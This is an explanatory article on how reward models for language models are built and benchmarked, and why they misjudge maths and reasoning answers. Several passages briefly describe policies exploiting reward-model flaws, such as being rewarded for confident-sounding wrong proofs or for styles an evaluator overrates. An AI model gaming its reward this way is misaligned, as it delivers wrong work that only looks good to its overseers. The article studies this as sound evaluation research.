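# How reward models are benchmarked, and why they misjudge mathematics and reasoning

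## What a reward model is and why its judgement is tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates the answer's quality, usually with a single number. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these ratings to train a language model, choose among its answers, and grade its work. The language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward.

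Benchmarks test reward models on prompts for which the better answer is already known. The reward model succeeds on an item if it gives that answer the highest score. Success rates vary greatly by subject. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models. One of the strongest, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored the right answer above three wrong ones on 96.4% of the safety items but only 69.9% of the maths items. The lower maths result may seem surprising, because a maths answer is right or wrong in a way that an essay isn't. It is probably due in part to what reward models learn from.

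### From a language model to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a *scalar reward model*, developers take an existing language model, the *base model*, and replace its final layer with a much smaller linear one. This new layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single number, the reward. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the usual arrangement, in which the layer uses the hidden state at the last token of the answer, so that one list of numbers has to represent the whole prompt and answer. The model processes the prompt and answer in a single pass and generates no text.

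According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), base models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones generally cope better with unfamiliar material. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training models to reason, is a typical recent example. Its developers put a linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, and trained the result for a single pass over a set of human preferences. Longer training gave worse results.

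Those preferences are comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one, called the *chosen* answer. The other is the *rejected* answer. Developers could ask people for marks out of ten instead, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable.

To get from comparisons to scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $r$, and that the bigger the gap in quality, the more likely people are to choose the better answer. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

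$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

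Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The strength of the correction to the gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about four and a half times as strong for the wrongly ordered pair as for the correctly ordered one.

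Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.5, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. So a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own, and an answer that gets 2.0 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that gets 0.5 on another. Anyone who wants to use rewards to grade answers has to get the pass mark from another source.

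The loss also contains no information about why the chosen answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces a problem to this gap. If most of the chosen answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may learn to reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant. These preferences may then outweigh a single wrong digit in a long solution.

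The formula does not require the labels to come from taste. A developer can take a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, label them chosen and rejected, and train with the same loss; the RLHF Book still classes the result as a Bradley–Terry model. Two other designs do not use pairs. An *outcome reward model* learns from single solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and estimates the probability that a solution ends in the right answer. That number does have a meaning by itself, if the estimate is accurate. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution separately, so it can in principle penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

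### Judges that write, and rewards inside a policy

A *generative reward model* keeps the base model's ability to write, and produces text, often reasoning, before giving a verdict. A general-purpose model that is prompted to do this, without being trained for it, is usually called an *LLM judge* (LLM stands for large language model). A well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots, asks the judge to compare two answers, explain briefly, and pick a winner or call a tie. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Making accuracy only one of six criteria is reasonable for chat but somewhat worrying for algebra.

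A scalar model scores each answer separately, while a judge can compare two answers directly. A judge's explanation can also be inspected, whereas a scalar reward comes with no reasons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of scalar rewards. Writing an explanation takes more computation, however, and can change the verdict. In some intermediate designs, the developer asks the model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "yes" as the reward.

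A reward can also come out of a model that nobody built as a reward model. This is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): fit a reward model to human preferences, then train the policy to get high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a *reference model*, normally the policy as it was before this stage. For any reward function $r$, the policy that strikes the best balance has a known form:

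$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

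$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is infeasible. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry probability, which depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. After training, the same term, called the *implicit reward*, can score any answer.

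For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose log-probability rose from −60 to −52 during training has an implicit reward of 0.8. An answer whose log-probability fell from −43 to −45 has an implicit reward of −0.2. The first answer has the higher reward, even though the second is still more likely under the trained model. The reward depends on the change in log-probability, so calculating it requires the reference model as well as the policy.

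Implicit rewards are convenient, but they tend to rank answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same data, with the same loss and base models, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. The implicit models relied more on the particular tokens in an answer, and they lost more accuracy when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On maths and code, however, after training on general chat data, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones or better. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO model with 8 billion parameters ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and a recent scalar model of the same size ranked 70.0% correctly. This comparison is looser because the two models also had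 different base models and training data.

### What people do with the scores

The original use of a reward model is to train the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a wrong solution to a maths problem outscores a right one, the update makes the wrong solution more likely. A single error hardly matters, but a run can involve thousands or millions of batches of answers. If the error has a regular cause, such as a tendency to overrate confident-sounding proofs, the policy is rewarded for that feature repeatedly. The policy also changes as it learns, so it starts to produce answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on.

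*Best-of-N sampling* leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt. If 15 of them are correct but the reward model scores the wrong one highest, the user gets the wrong answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a larger N raises the chance that at least one answer is correct, but also the chance that one exploits a flaw in the reward model.

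The third use is grading how good an answer is, for example to measure a policy's ability or to filter solutions before using them as training data. A wrong answer that the grader accepts, a *false positive*, inflates the measurement or puts a false solution into the training set. Often there is only one answer to grade, which makes a Bradley–Terry reward awkward because it is only meaningful relative to another answer to the same prompt. If the correct result is known and has a simple form, a program can check the answer without a reward model. The difficult cases include proofs, explanations, and problems whose answer nobody has written down.

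*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that models of human preference serve both as rewards in training and as automated evaluators. If the reward model and the evaluator overrate the same kind of answer, a policy could learn to give such answers in training and then score well for them in evaluation.

### Preferred and correct

A coat costs $80. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay?

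Answer A restates the question and works through it in numbered steps. It subtracts 25% of $80, which is $20, to get a reduced price of $60. Then it calculates the tax as 10% of $80, which is $8, and gives a total of $68 in bold. Answer B is the single line 80 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 66. B is correct. A's only mistake is in the last step, where it calculates the tax on the original price instead of the reduced one.

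The answer that most chatbot users prefer isn't necessarily the correct one. Suppose most users vote for answer A, but only answer B is correct, and a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. If the benchmark's label records the users' votes, the reward model has judged this item correctly. If the label records correctness, the same scores count as a mistake.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark that tests separately whether a reward model agrees with human preferences and whether it recognises correct answers. The first part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and 2,564 of those votes concern maths prompts. The second part uses problems from existing tests with checkable solutions. Four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and programs marked each answer right or wrong. A reward model's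 accuracy on "maths" can therefore mean either how well it matches users' votes or how well it identifies correct answers. The researchers connect the two parts by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, which seems fair for experts who take the time to check.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of scalar reward models, notes that the people who label preference data may lack expertise in some maths and coding problems. Its developers split a set of trusted human labels into objective and subjective ones, and measured how well different ways of labelling reproduced them. People working with help from language models matched 87% of the objective labels and 77% of the subjective ones. People working without that help did worse, particularly on the objective labels, where they could have found the right answer by looking things up or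 checking a calculation. A reward model that fits its training labels closely can therefore learn some of the annotators' mistakes.

For a long time nobody had a good way to measure a reward model's judgement. The most direct test is to train a policy with the model and see how the policy turns out, but this is slow and expensive. The alternative was to hold back some preference pairs and check the model on those. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report that accuracy on the older preference datasets topped out at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another, and that several newer datasets had no test set at all. Their benchmark, RewardBench, released in March 2024, was the first made for reward models. They looked for pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a false statement in the other,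 and checked the labels by hand. A good reward model should choose the right answer in every such pair, so differences in taste can't explain a score of 75%.

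## How a benchmark turns rewards into a score

Whether 75% is a good result depends on how the benchmark counts successes. Suppose a reward model gives the correct solution to a maths problem a reward of 1.4, and gives three wrong solutions 0.9, −0.3 and 1.6. The same rewards count as a success if the benchmark pairs the correct solution with the one at 0.9, but as a failure if it uses all three wrong solutions, because 1.6 is more than 1.4.

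Most of the scoring rules use only the order of the rewards, so a correct answer that scores 0.01 above the wrong ones counts as much as one that scores 5 above them. This loses some information, but it is reasonable because, as Malik and colleagues point out, reward models can have very different score ranges. A gap of 2 may be large for one model and tiny for another.

### One, three or nine wrong answers

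Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench uses the simplest rule, counting a pair as a win if the chosen answer gets a higher reward than the rejected one. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs won. A model that assigns rewards at random wins half the time, so the chance level is 50%.

In five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, each item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model succeeds only if the correct answer outscores all three. The share of successes is the *best-of-4 accuracy*. For $n$ items with $m$ wrong answers each, the general formula is

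$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > \max_{j \le m} r(x_i, y_{ij}^{r}) \Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. When rewards are random, each of the $m+1$ answers is equally likely to come top, so the chance level is $1/(m+1)$. That is 50% with one wrong answer and 25% with three. Malik and colleagues wanted the lower chance level because it leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score, which matters most in the hardest domains.

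*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with nine wrong ones for each problem, which lowers the chance level to 10%. The solutions come from 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which uses the benchmark. Kim and colleagues object to pairs because a reward model may rank one wrong solution correctly and still overrate many others. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also concludes that a reliable test needs several comparisons per prompt. Using many wrong answers is also closer to how best-of-N sampling uses rewards.

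Beating all nine is a strict requirement, so RewardMATH also has a more lenient score, the *mean reciprocal rank*. A correct solution ranked first earns 1, one ranked second earns 1/2, and one ranked last of ten earns 1/10. The benchmark averages these values over all problems. Random rewards give $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10})/10 \approx 0.29$. A model that ranked the correct solution second on every problem would have an accuracy of zero but a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5.

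These rules are easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues' survey of reward modelling, for example, mislabels RewardMATH's metric as pairwise accuracy. Chance is 50% under pairwise accuracy, so a reader would think a model that scored 30% did much worse than chance. Chance on RewardMATH is actually 10%, so the model did three times as well as chance.

Scalar reward models rarely give two answers the same reward because their outputs are finely graded, but LLM judges often rate answers on a short scale and give several the same mark. The formula above uses a strict inequality, so a tie for first place counts as a failure. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most LLM judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero on RewardMATH, and most gave every solution the same mark.

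On RewardBench 2 the same behaviour would earn 25%. Malik and colleagues have judges rate each answer from 1 to 10 and give partial credit when the correct answer ties for the top mark: 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. The credit equals the chance of picking the correct answer if the tie were broken at random. Stanford's AIMS Lab has published item-by-item results for 188 models on RewardBench 2, and only about 2% of those results are ties. Partial credit therefore matters little for most models, though it can matter a lot for a particular judge.

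Malik and colleagues also try a second prompt, which shows a judge all four answers at once and asks for the best. They report whichever prompt gives that judge the better result. This favors the judges, because scalar models get only one attempt.

### Questions with several correct answers

The sixth domain of RewardBench 2, Ties, consists of 102 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every correct answer higher than every wrong one, without scoring any correct answer much higher than another.

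The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. Suppose a model gives the correct answers red, green and violet rewards of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4, and gives brown, which is wrong, 1.0. Every correct answer scores above the wrong one, so the model passes the accuracy check. The other check requires the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Here the gap is 1.4 and the spread is 0.6, so the model passes this check too. If red had received 5.0, the spread would have been 2.6, and the model would have passed only the accuracy check. Unlike the other rules, this one uses the sizes of gaps, but it compares them only within one model's rewards for one prompt, so differences in scale between models don't matter.

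With seven correct and seven wrong answers, there are 3,432 ways to choose which seven rank highest, so random rewards pass the accuracy check once in 3,432 tries on average. According to the code repository for *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), some Ties questions have more than 20 answers. Judges therefore have to rate the answers one at a time.

### Judges that see both answers

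An LLM judge that reads two answers side by side may favour whichever comes first, a problem that scalar models don't have. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore shows the judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The benchmark has 350 pairs, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The judge gets the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. It gets nothing if it contradicts itself or calls a tie both times.

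This changes the chance level by an amount that depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that flips a coin independently at each showing picks the correct answer twice in a row 25% of the time. A judge that always picks the first answer contradicts itself on every pair and gets 0%. A judge that chooses at random between "first", "second" and "tie" gets 1/3, because it is right both times in 1/9 of cases and right once with one tie in 2/9. But a random scalar model still gets 50%, because it prefers the same answer in both orders.

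The differences remain when judges know something. Imagine three judges that each recognise the correct answer in 40% of the pairs and have no idea about the other 60%:

| What the judge does when it has no idea | One showing, random order | JudgeBench rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a coin each time | 70% | 55% |
| Always picks the first answer | 70% | 40% |
| Follows an irrelevant but stable taste | 70% | 70% |

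A consistent preference might be one for longer answers, on a set of pairs where length is unrelated to correctness. The position-biased judge's low score is justified in one sense, since nobody should rely on a verdict that reverses when the answers swap places. But the score measures consistency as well as knowledge.

Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing for judges as well as for reward models. They describe GPT-4o with a plain prompt, which scored 50.9%, as no better than random, though a judge that flipped coins would get only about half that score. PandaLM, an older judge, scored 13.1%, which is lower than coin-flipping would get. Ignorance alone doesn't explain such a low score, so PandaLM must often have changed its verdict with the order, called ties, or consistently chosen the wrong answer.

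The same problem affects comparisons between judges and scalar models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both scored 64.3%, and Tan and colleagues call them comparable. The judge, however, had to be right in both orders. If it called no ties and chose a different answer in each order whenever it failed, it was right in half of those showings, and its accuracy on single showings was 82%. If it was wrong in both orders whenever it failed, its accuracy on single showings was only 64%. The published score doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so the judge may have been considerably better than the scalar model at spotting the correct answer.

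### Converting one score into another

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either recognises the correct answer or picks at random. If it recognises the answer on a share $k$ of the items, and is right at the chance level $c$ on the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

If accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a best-of-4 accuracy of 70% becomes $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$. A pairwise accuracy of 80% also becomes $(0.80 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60$, as does an accuracy of 64% when the correct answer competes against nine wrong ones. So a drop from 80% on pairs to 70% on a best-of-4 test doesn't necessarily mean the problems are harder.

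The result is negative when a model does worse than chance. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on flipped preferences, and one of them averaged 6.1% on RewardBench 2. Such a model has learned much about which answers are better, but it gives higher scores to the worse ones.

The correction is only a rough guide, because reward models don't guess in this way. A model may rank most wrong answers correctly and fall for one that looks particularly convincing. Take 100 best-of-4 items, which contain 300 comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer, and a model that succeeds on 70 of them. On those 70 it wins all 210 comparisons. On each of the other 30 it loses at least one comparison and at most three. If it loses one each time, it wins 270 of the 300, which is a pairwise accuracy of 90%. If it loses all three each time, it wins 210, or 70%. A best-of-4 accuracy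 of 70% is therefore compatible with any pairwise accuracy from 70% to 90%. In general, with $m$ wrong answers, the pairwise accuracy $p$ must satisfy

$$a \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-a}{m}$$

This bound helps us estimate how much of the drop in accuracy from the maths part of RewardBench to RewardMATH could come from the change of rule. *AceMath* (2024), a report on language models and reward models for maths, compares the two, which draw their problems from the same set of 500. Accuracy was above 95% on RewardBench's pairs, but most reward models got around 30% or less on RewardMATH.

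A model with a pairwise accuracy of 95% gets one comparison in 20 wrong. With nine wrong answers per problem, that makes 45 errors per 100 problems. Even if every error fell on a different problem, the model would still succeed on 55 of them. The stricter rule alone could therefore lower its score to 55% at worst, so a model that fell from 95% to 30% must also have faced answers that were harder to tell apart. *AceMath* suggests that RewardBench's pairs are easier partly because humans wrote the correct solutions and machines wrote the wrong ones, so the two differ in style.

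A single estimate, rather than a range, requires an assumption about how the losses are distributed. The simplest is that a model wins each comparison independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, the model beats all of three rivals $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. It beats all of nine rivals, the number in each RewardMATH problem, $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of the time, so it would fail on most of that benchmark.

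Assuming that the nine comparisons are independent underestimates a scalar model's chance of winning them all, though, because the same reward for the correct answer enters each one. If that reward happens to be high, the model is likely to win all nine. For example, a model that assigns rewards at random wins each comparison half the time, so independence would give it a $0.5^9$, or about 0.2%, chance of winning all nine, when its true chance is 10%.

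It may be more realistic to assume that rewards for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for correct answers centered on a higher reward. If the curves are far enough apart to give a pairwise accuracy of 90%, the model scores the correct answer above all the wrong ones 78% of the time when there are three wrong answers and 61% of the time when there are nine.

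| Wrong answers per item | Chance level | Score that corrects to 0.60 | 90% pairwise, independent | 90% pairwise, bell curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 9 | 10% | 64% | 39% | 61% |

Correcting the last column for chance gives 0.80, 0.71 and 0.57. The imaginary model is the same in all three rows, so scores from tests with different numbers of wrong answers aren't interchangeable even after correction. The correction helps prevent gross mistakes, such as reading 70% on a best-of-4 test as worse than 75% on pairs, but it isn't accurate enough to rank two models scored on different tests.

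### Sampling error

The 183 maths items in RewardBench 2 are a small sample of the maths questions that people might ask. With another 183 of the same kind, a model's score would come out somewhat different. If the items are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy $a$ on $n$ items is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a score of 70% on 183 items, the margin of error is about 6.6 points, so the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 77%. JudgeBench has only 56 maths pairs. A judge that gets 46 of them right scores 82%, with a margin of 10 points either way. On its 42 coding pairs, a score of 50% has a margin of 15 points. A benchmark would need about 900 items to reduce the margin for a 70% score to 3 points.

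Converting percentages back into items shows that the decimal place overstates the test's precision. Three of the leading models on RewardBench 2, including INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, score 69.9% in maths, which is 128 of 183 items. Another scores 70.5%, which is 129 items.

Using more wrong answers per item slightly reduces the margin of error on the corrected score. Suppose a model's corrected score is 0.60 on 183 items. If each item has one wrong answer, the raw score is 80% and the margin is about 0.12. If each has three, the raw score is 70% and the margin is about 0.09. Guessing succeeds less often with three wrong answers, so each success is better evidence that the model distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones.

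These margins apply to one model's score. When two models take the same test, the margin on the difference between their scores can be much smaller, because both face the same lucky or unlucky selection of questions. Suppose one model gets 128 of the 183 questions right and another gets 137. If they disagree on only 11 questions and the higher-scoring model is right on ten of those, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If they disagree on 41 questions and the split is 25 to 16, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Because the totals are the same in both cases, judging whether one reward model really beats another requires the results on each question.

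Sampling error doesn't include the effect of wrong labels or of questions that differ from what users ask. A bigger test of the same kind would have a smaller margin of error, but it would still have these problems.

### How sections become a single number

A leaderboard usually ranks models by one overall score, so its designers must decide how much each subject counts. Lambert and colleagues mostly weight by the number of items. In the Chat section of RewardBench, for instance, every pair counts equally, so a subset of 100 pairs counts more than a subset of 28.

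They make an exception for the Reasoning section, which has 447 maths pairs and 984 coding pairs. Counting every pair equally would make coding more than two thirds of the score, so they count each maths pair 2.2 times as much as a coding pair, which gives the two subjects equal weight. For example, results in Ai2's repository show that a model called beaver-7b-v1.0-cost got 628 of the coding pairs right (63.8%) and 132 of the maths pairs (29.5%). Its Reasoning score is 46.7%, slightly below chance, but would be 53.1%, slightly above chance, if every pair counted equally.

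Neither number is much use to somebody interested in maths. A Reasoning score of 75% could mean 75% in both coding and maths, or it could mean 100% in coding and 50% in maths, which is what guessing would score.

The overall RewardBench score averages the Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning sections with a fifth, Prior Sets, made up of older preference data. Prior Sets gets half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined. Lambert and colleagues average its four datasets without regard to size, so an item from the smallest (221 items) counts about 41 times as much as one from the largest (9,000). Maths is half of the Reasoning section, which has a weight of 1 out of a total of 4.5, so maths makes up 11% of the overall score and a model that lost 20 points in it would drop only 2.2 points overall.

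RewardBench 2 uses a simpler formula, the plain average of its six domain scores. The domains range from 102 items in Ties to 495 in Focus, which tests whether a model prefers answers that stay on topic. Maths has 10% of the items but makes up 17% of the score, and each maths item counts 2.7 times as much as a Focus item. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 76.5%, but it would score about 81% if every item counted equally, because its best domains, Safety and Focus, are among the biggest. Guessing would score about 21% overall, since it gets 25% in five domains and almost nothing in Ties.

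Equal weighting is reasonable when nobody knows which domains a user will care about, but it gives small domains a large share of the noise in the overall score. If each Ties question is treated as pass or fail, the 95% margin of error on INF-ORM's overall score is about 2.2 points, even though the benchmark has 1,865 items. The top eight models in Malik and colleagues' results score between 75.3% and 77.2%, so their order could easily change with a fresh set of questions.

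An average can also hide differences that matter. Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge, and INF-ORM both score 76.5% overall, but Claude is 5 points better in maths and 7 points worse in safety. JudgeBench's overall score is weighted differently. Tan and colleagues pool all 350 pairs, 154 of which test general knowledge, so knowledge makes up 44% of the score and maths 16%. Someone choosing a reward model to check algebra should look up the maths score, the number of items behind it, and the chance level under the scoring rule used.

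## How the maths and reasoning test items are made

Two benchmarks can use the same maths problems and scoring rule and still measure different abilities. In the example of the discounted coat, the short answer was the correct one. A reward model that can calculate percentages would rate it higher, but so would one that simply favours short answers. If most of a benchmark's items were like this, a high score wouldn't distinguish between the two.

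Every item needs a prompt, a correct answer, at least one wrong answer, and a way to tell which is correct. Benchmarks differ in all four, and some design choices let a reward model score well without checking the maths.

### Human solutions and machine mistakes

Lambert and colleagues took RewardBench's 447 maths pairs from PRM800K, a dataset of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems in which people rated each step. The correct answer in each pair is a reference solution that a person wrote. The wrong answer comes from a version of GPT-4 that hadn't yet been trained to be a helpful assistant.

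The 984 coding pairs come from 164 programming tasks, each in six languages. Each pair contains a correct program and a buggy one, which often differ by only one or two tokens. A preference for brevity or tidy formatting therefore does little to help a reward model pick the correct program.

The maths pairs lack this safeguard. Kim and colleagues point out that people often skip steps when writing out solutions, and *AceMath* describes the human solutions as typically shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones. A reward model can therefore get a pair right by detecting which solution a person wrote.

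A model with no mathematical ability and no relevant bias would get about half of these pairs right, so beaver-7b-v1.0-cost's score of 29.5% is far too low to be chance. That model was almost certainly responding to a feature that the wrong solutions share, such as their length. A model with the opposite bias would have scored about 70% with no more mathematical ability.

*AceMath* collects results that support the same conclusion. On RewardBench's maths pairs, GPT-4o as a judge scored 72.5%, while Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, a small process reward model, scored 94.4%. It seems unlikely that the small model is that much better at spotting mistakes, and on RewardMATH GPT-4o scored higher, at 26.0% against 17.2%. The small model's lead on RewardBench may also be partly due to overlap between its training data and the test.

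The difference in style can also lower a model's score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, another process reward model, scored 78.5% on RewardBench's maths pairs but 51.3% on RewardMATH, where most models did far worse. *AceMath* suggests that the human solutions in RewardBench lack the explicit steps that this model learned to score. Someone choosing between models by their RewardBench scores would have picked ArmoRM-Llama3-8B over it, which scored 98.7% there but 20.5% on RewardMATH.

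In RewardMATH, each correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of a human-written one, so its style is closer to that of the wrong solutions it is compared with. Kim and colleagues also tested different combinations of the two benchmarks' correct and wrong solutions. They concluded that a reliable test needs both a smaller difference in style and more wrong answers per problem.

Rewriting doesn't remove every clue to which solution is correct. GPT-4 helped write every correct solution, while the wrong ones come from many models, so a reward model that favoured GPT-4's prose would have an advantage. Such a bias is plausible, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. But most models still did badly on RewardMATH, so the clue can't have helped them much.

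### Right and wrong answers from one model

A more thorough remedy is to get both answers from the same model. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write several solutions to each problem, using a setting that makes its answers vary. Programs compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran unit tests on the code, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They dropped any problem for which GPT-4o's solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

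This left 228 coding items out of 984, and 529 maths items. (The paper says that it started with 447 maths prompts, so either some prompts supplied more than one item or one of the numbers is wrong.)

GPT-4o also rewrote each solution in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Correct and wrong maths solutions average nearly the same length within each style. The concise versions average 319 and 321 tokens, and the formatted versions both average 720. A general preference for shorter or longer answers therefore shouldn't help a reward model much when the styles match. The benchmark also compares solutions in different styles, such as a concise correct solution with a formatted wrong one, for a total of nine comparisons per item.

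When a model rewrites a solution as a summary, it may fix a mistake without flagging it, or add a mistake to a sound solution. Liu and colleagues say that human annotators verified the answers, which should have caught some of these cases.

Frick and colleagues also compare answers from a single model, but they use four models in turn. For the correctness part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), they took prompts from five existing tests:

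- MMLU-Pro, on general knowledge
- MATH, on competition maths
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- MBPP-Plus, on programming
- IFEval, on following instructions

Each of the 2,555 prompts has 32 answers, all from the same model. For the pairwise score, the researchers draw five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They prefer this method to planting errors because the mistakes are ones a model makes in normal use.

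That preference has some support. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared wrong answers that models gave without being asked to make mistakes with ones they wrote when told to include subtle errors. The unintended errors were harder for reward models to catch. Results on planted errors may therefore be too optimistic, although this finding may not carry over to planted one-token bugs, which aren't much like factual errors in an essay.

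Even when both answers come from one model, length can still predict which is correct. Frick and colleagues include a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that always prefers the longer answer. It scores 50% on the maths pairs, the same as guessing, but 31% on the programming pairs, where the longer answer is usually wrong. Always choosing the shorter program would therefore score about 69%, higher than 14 of the 15 reward models and prompted judges in their comparison. Athene-RM-70B, for example, scored 68%. A programming score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find bugs unless it is well above 69%.

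### Questions that a model gets right only some of the time

Tan and colleagues hold that an answer should first follow the instructions, then be factually and logically correct, and only then match people's taste in style. Each criterion matters only if the answers are equal on the ones before it. If somebody asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. If both answers attempt the question, the correct one is better, however plain its style.

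JudgeBench mostly tests the second criterion. Its general-knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, its reasoning and maths questions from LiveBench (which includes logic puzzles and maths-competition problems), and its coding questions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and the researchers keep only the questions it gets right at least once and wrong at least once. They reason that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

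This selects for hard questions. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each question. If it solves a question half the time, there is a 99% chance that the eight will include both right and wrong answers. The chance falls to 34% for a question it solves 95% of the time, and to 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. Nearly all the easy questions are therefore removed, along with the ones GPT-4o has almost no chance of solving. A judge that scores 64% on the remaining questions may still be right much more often on ordinary ones.

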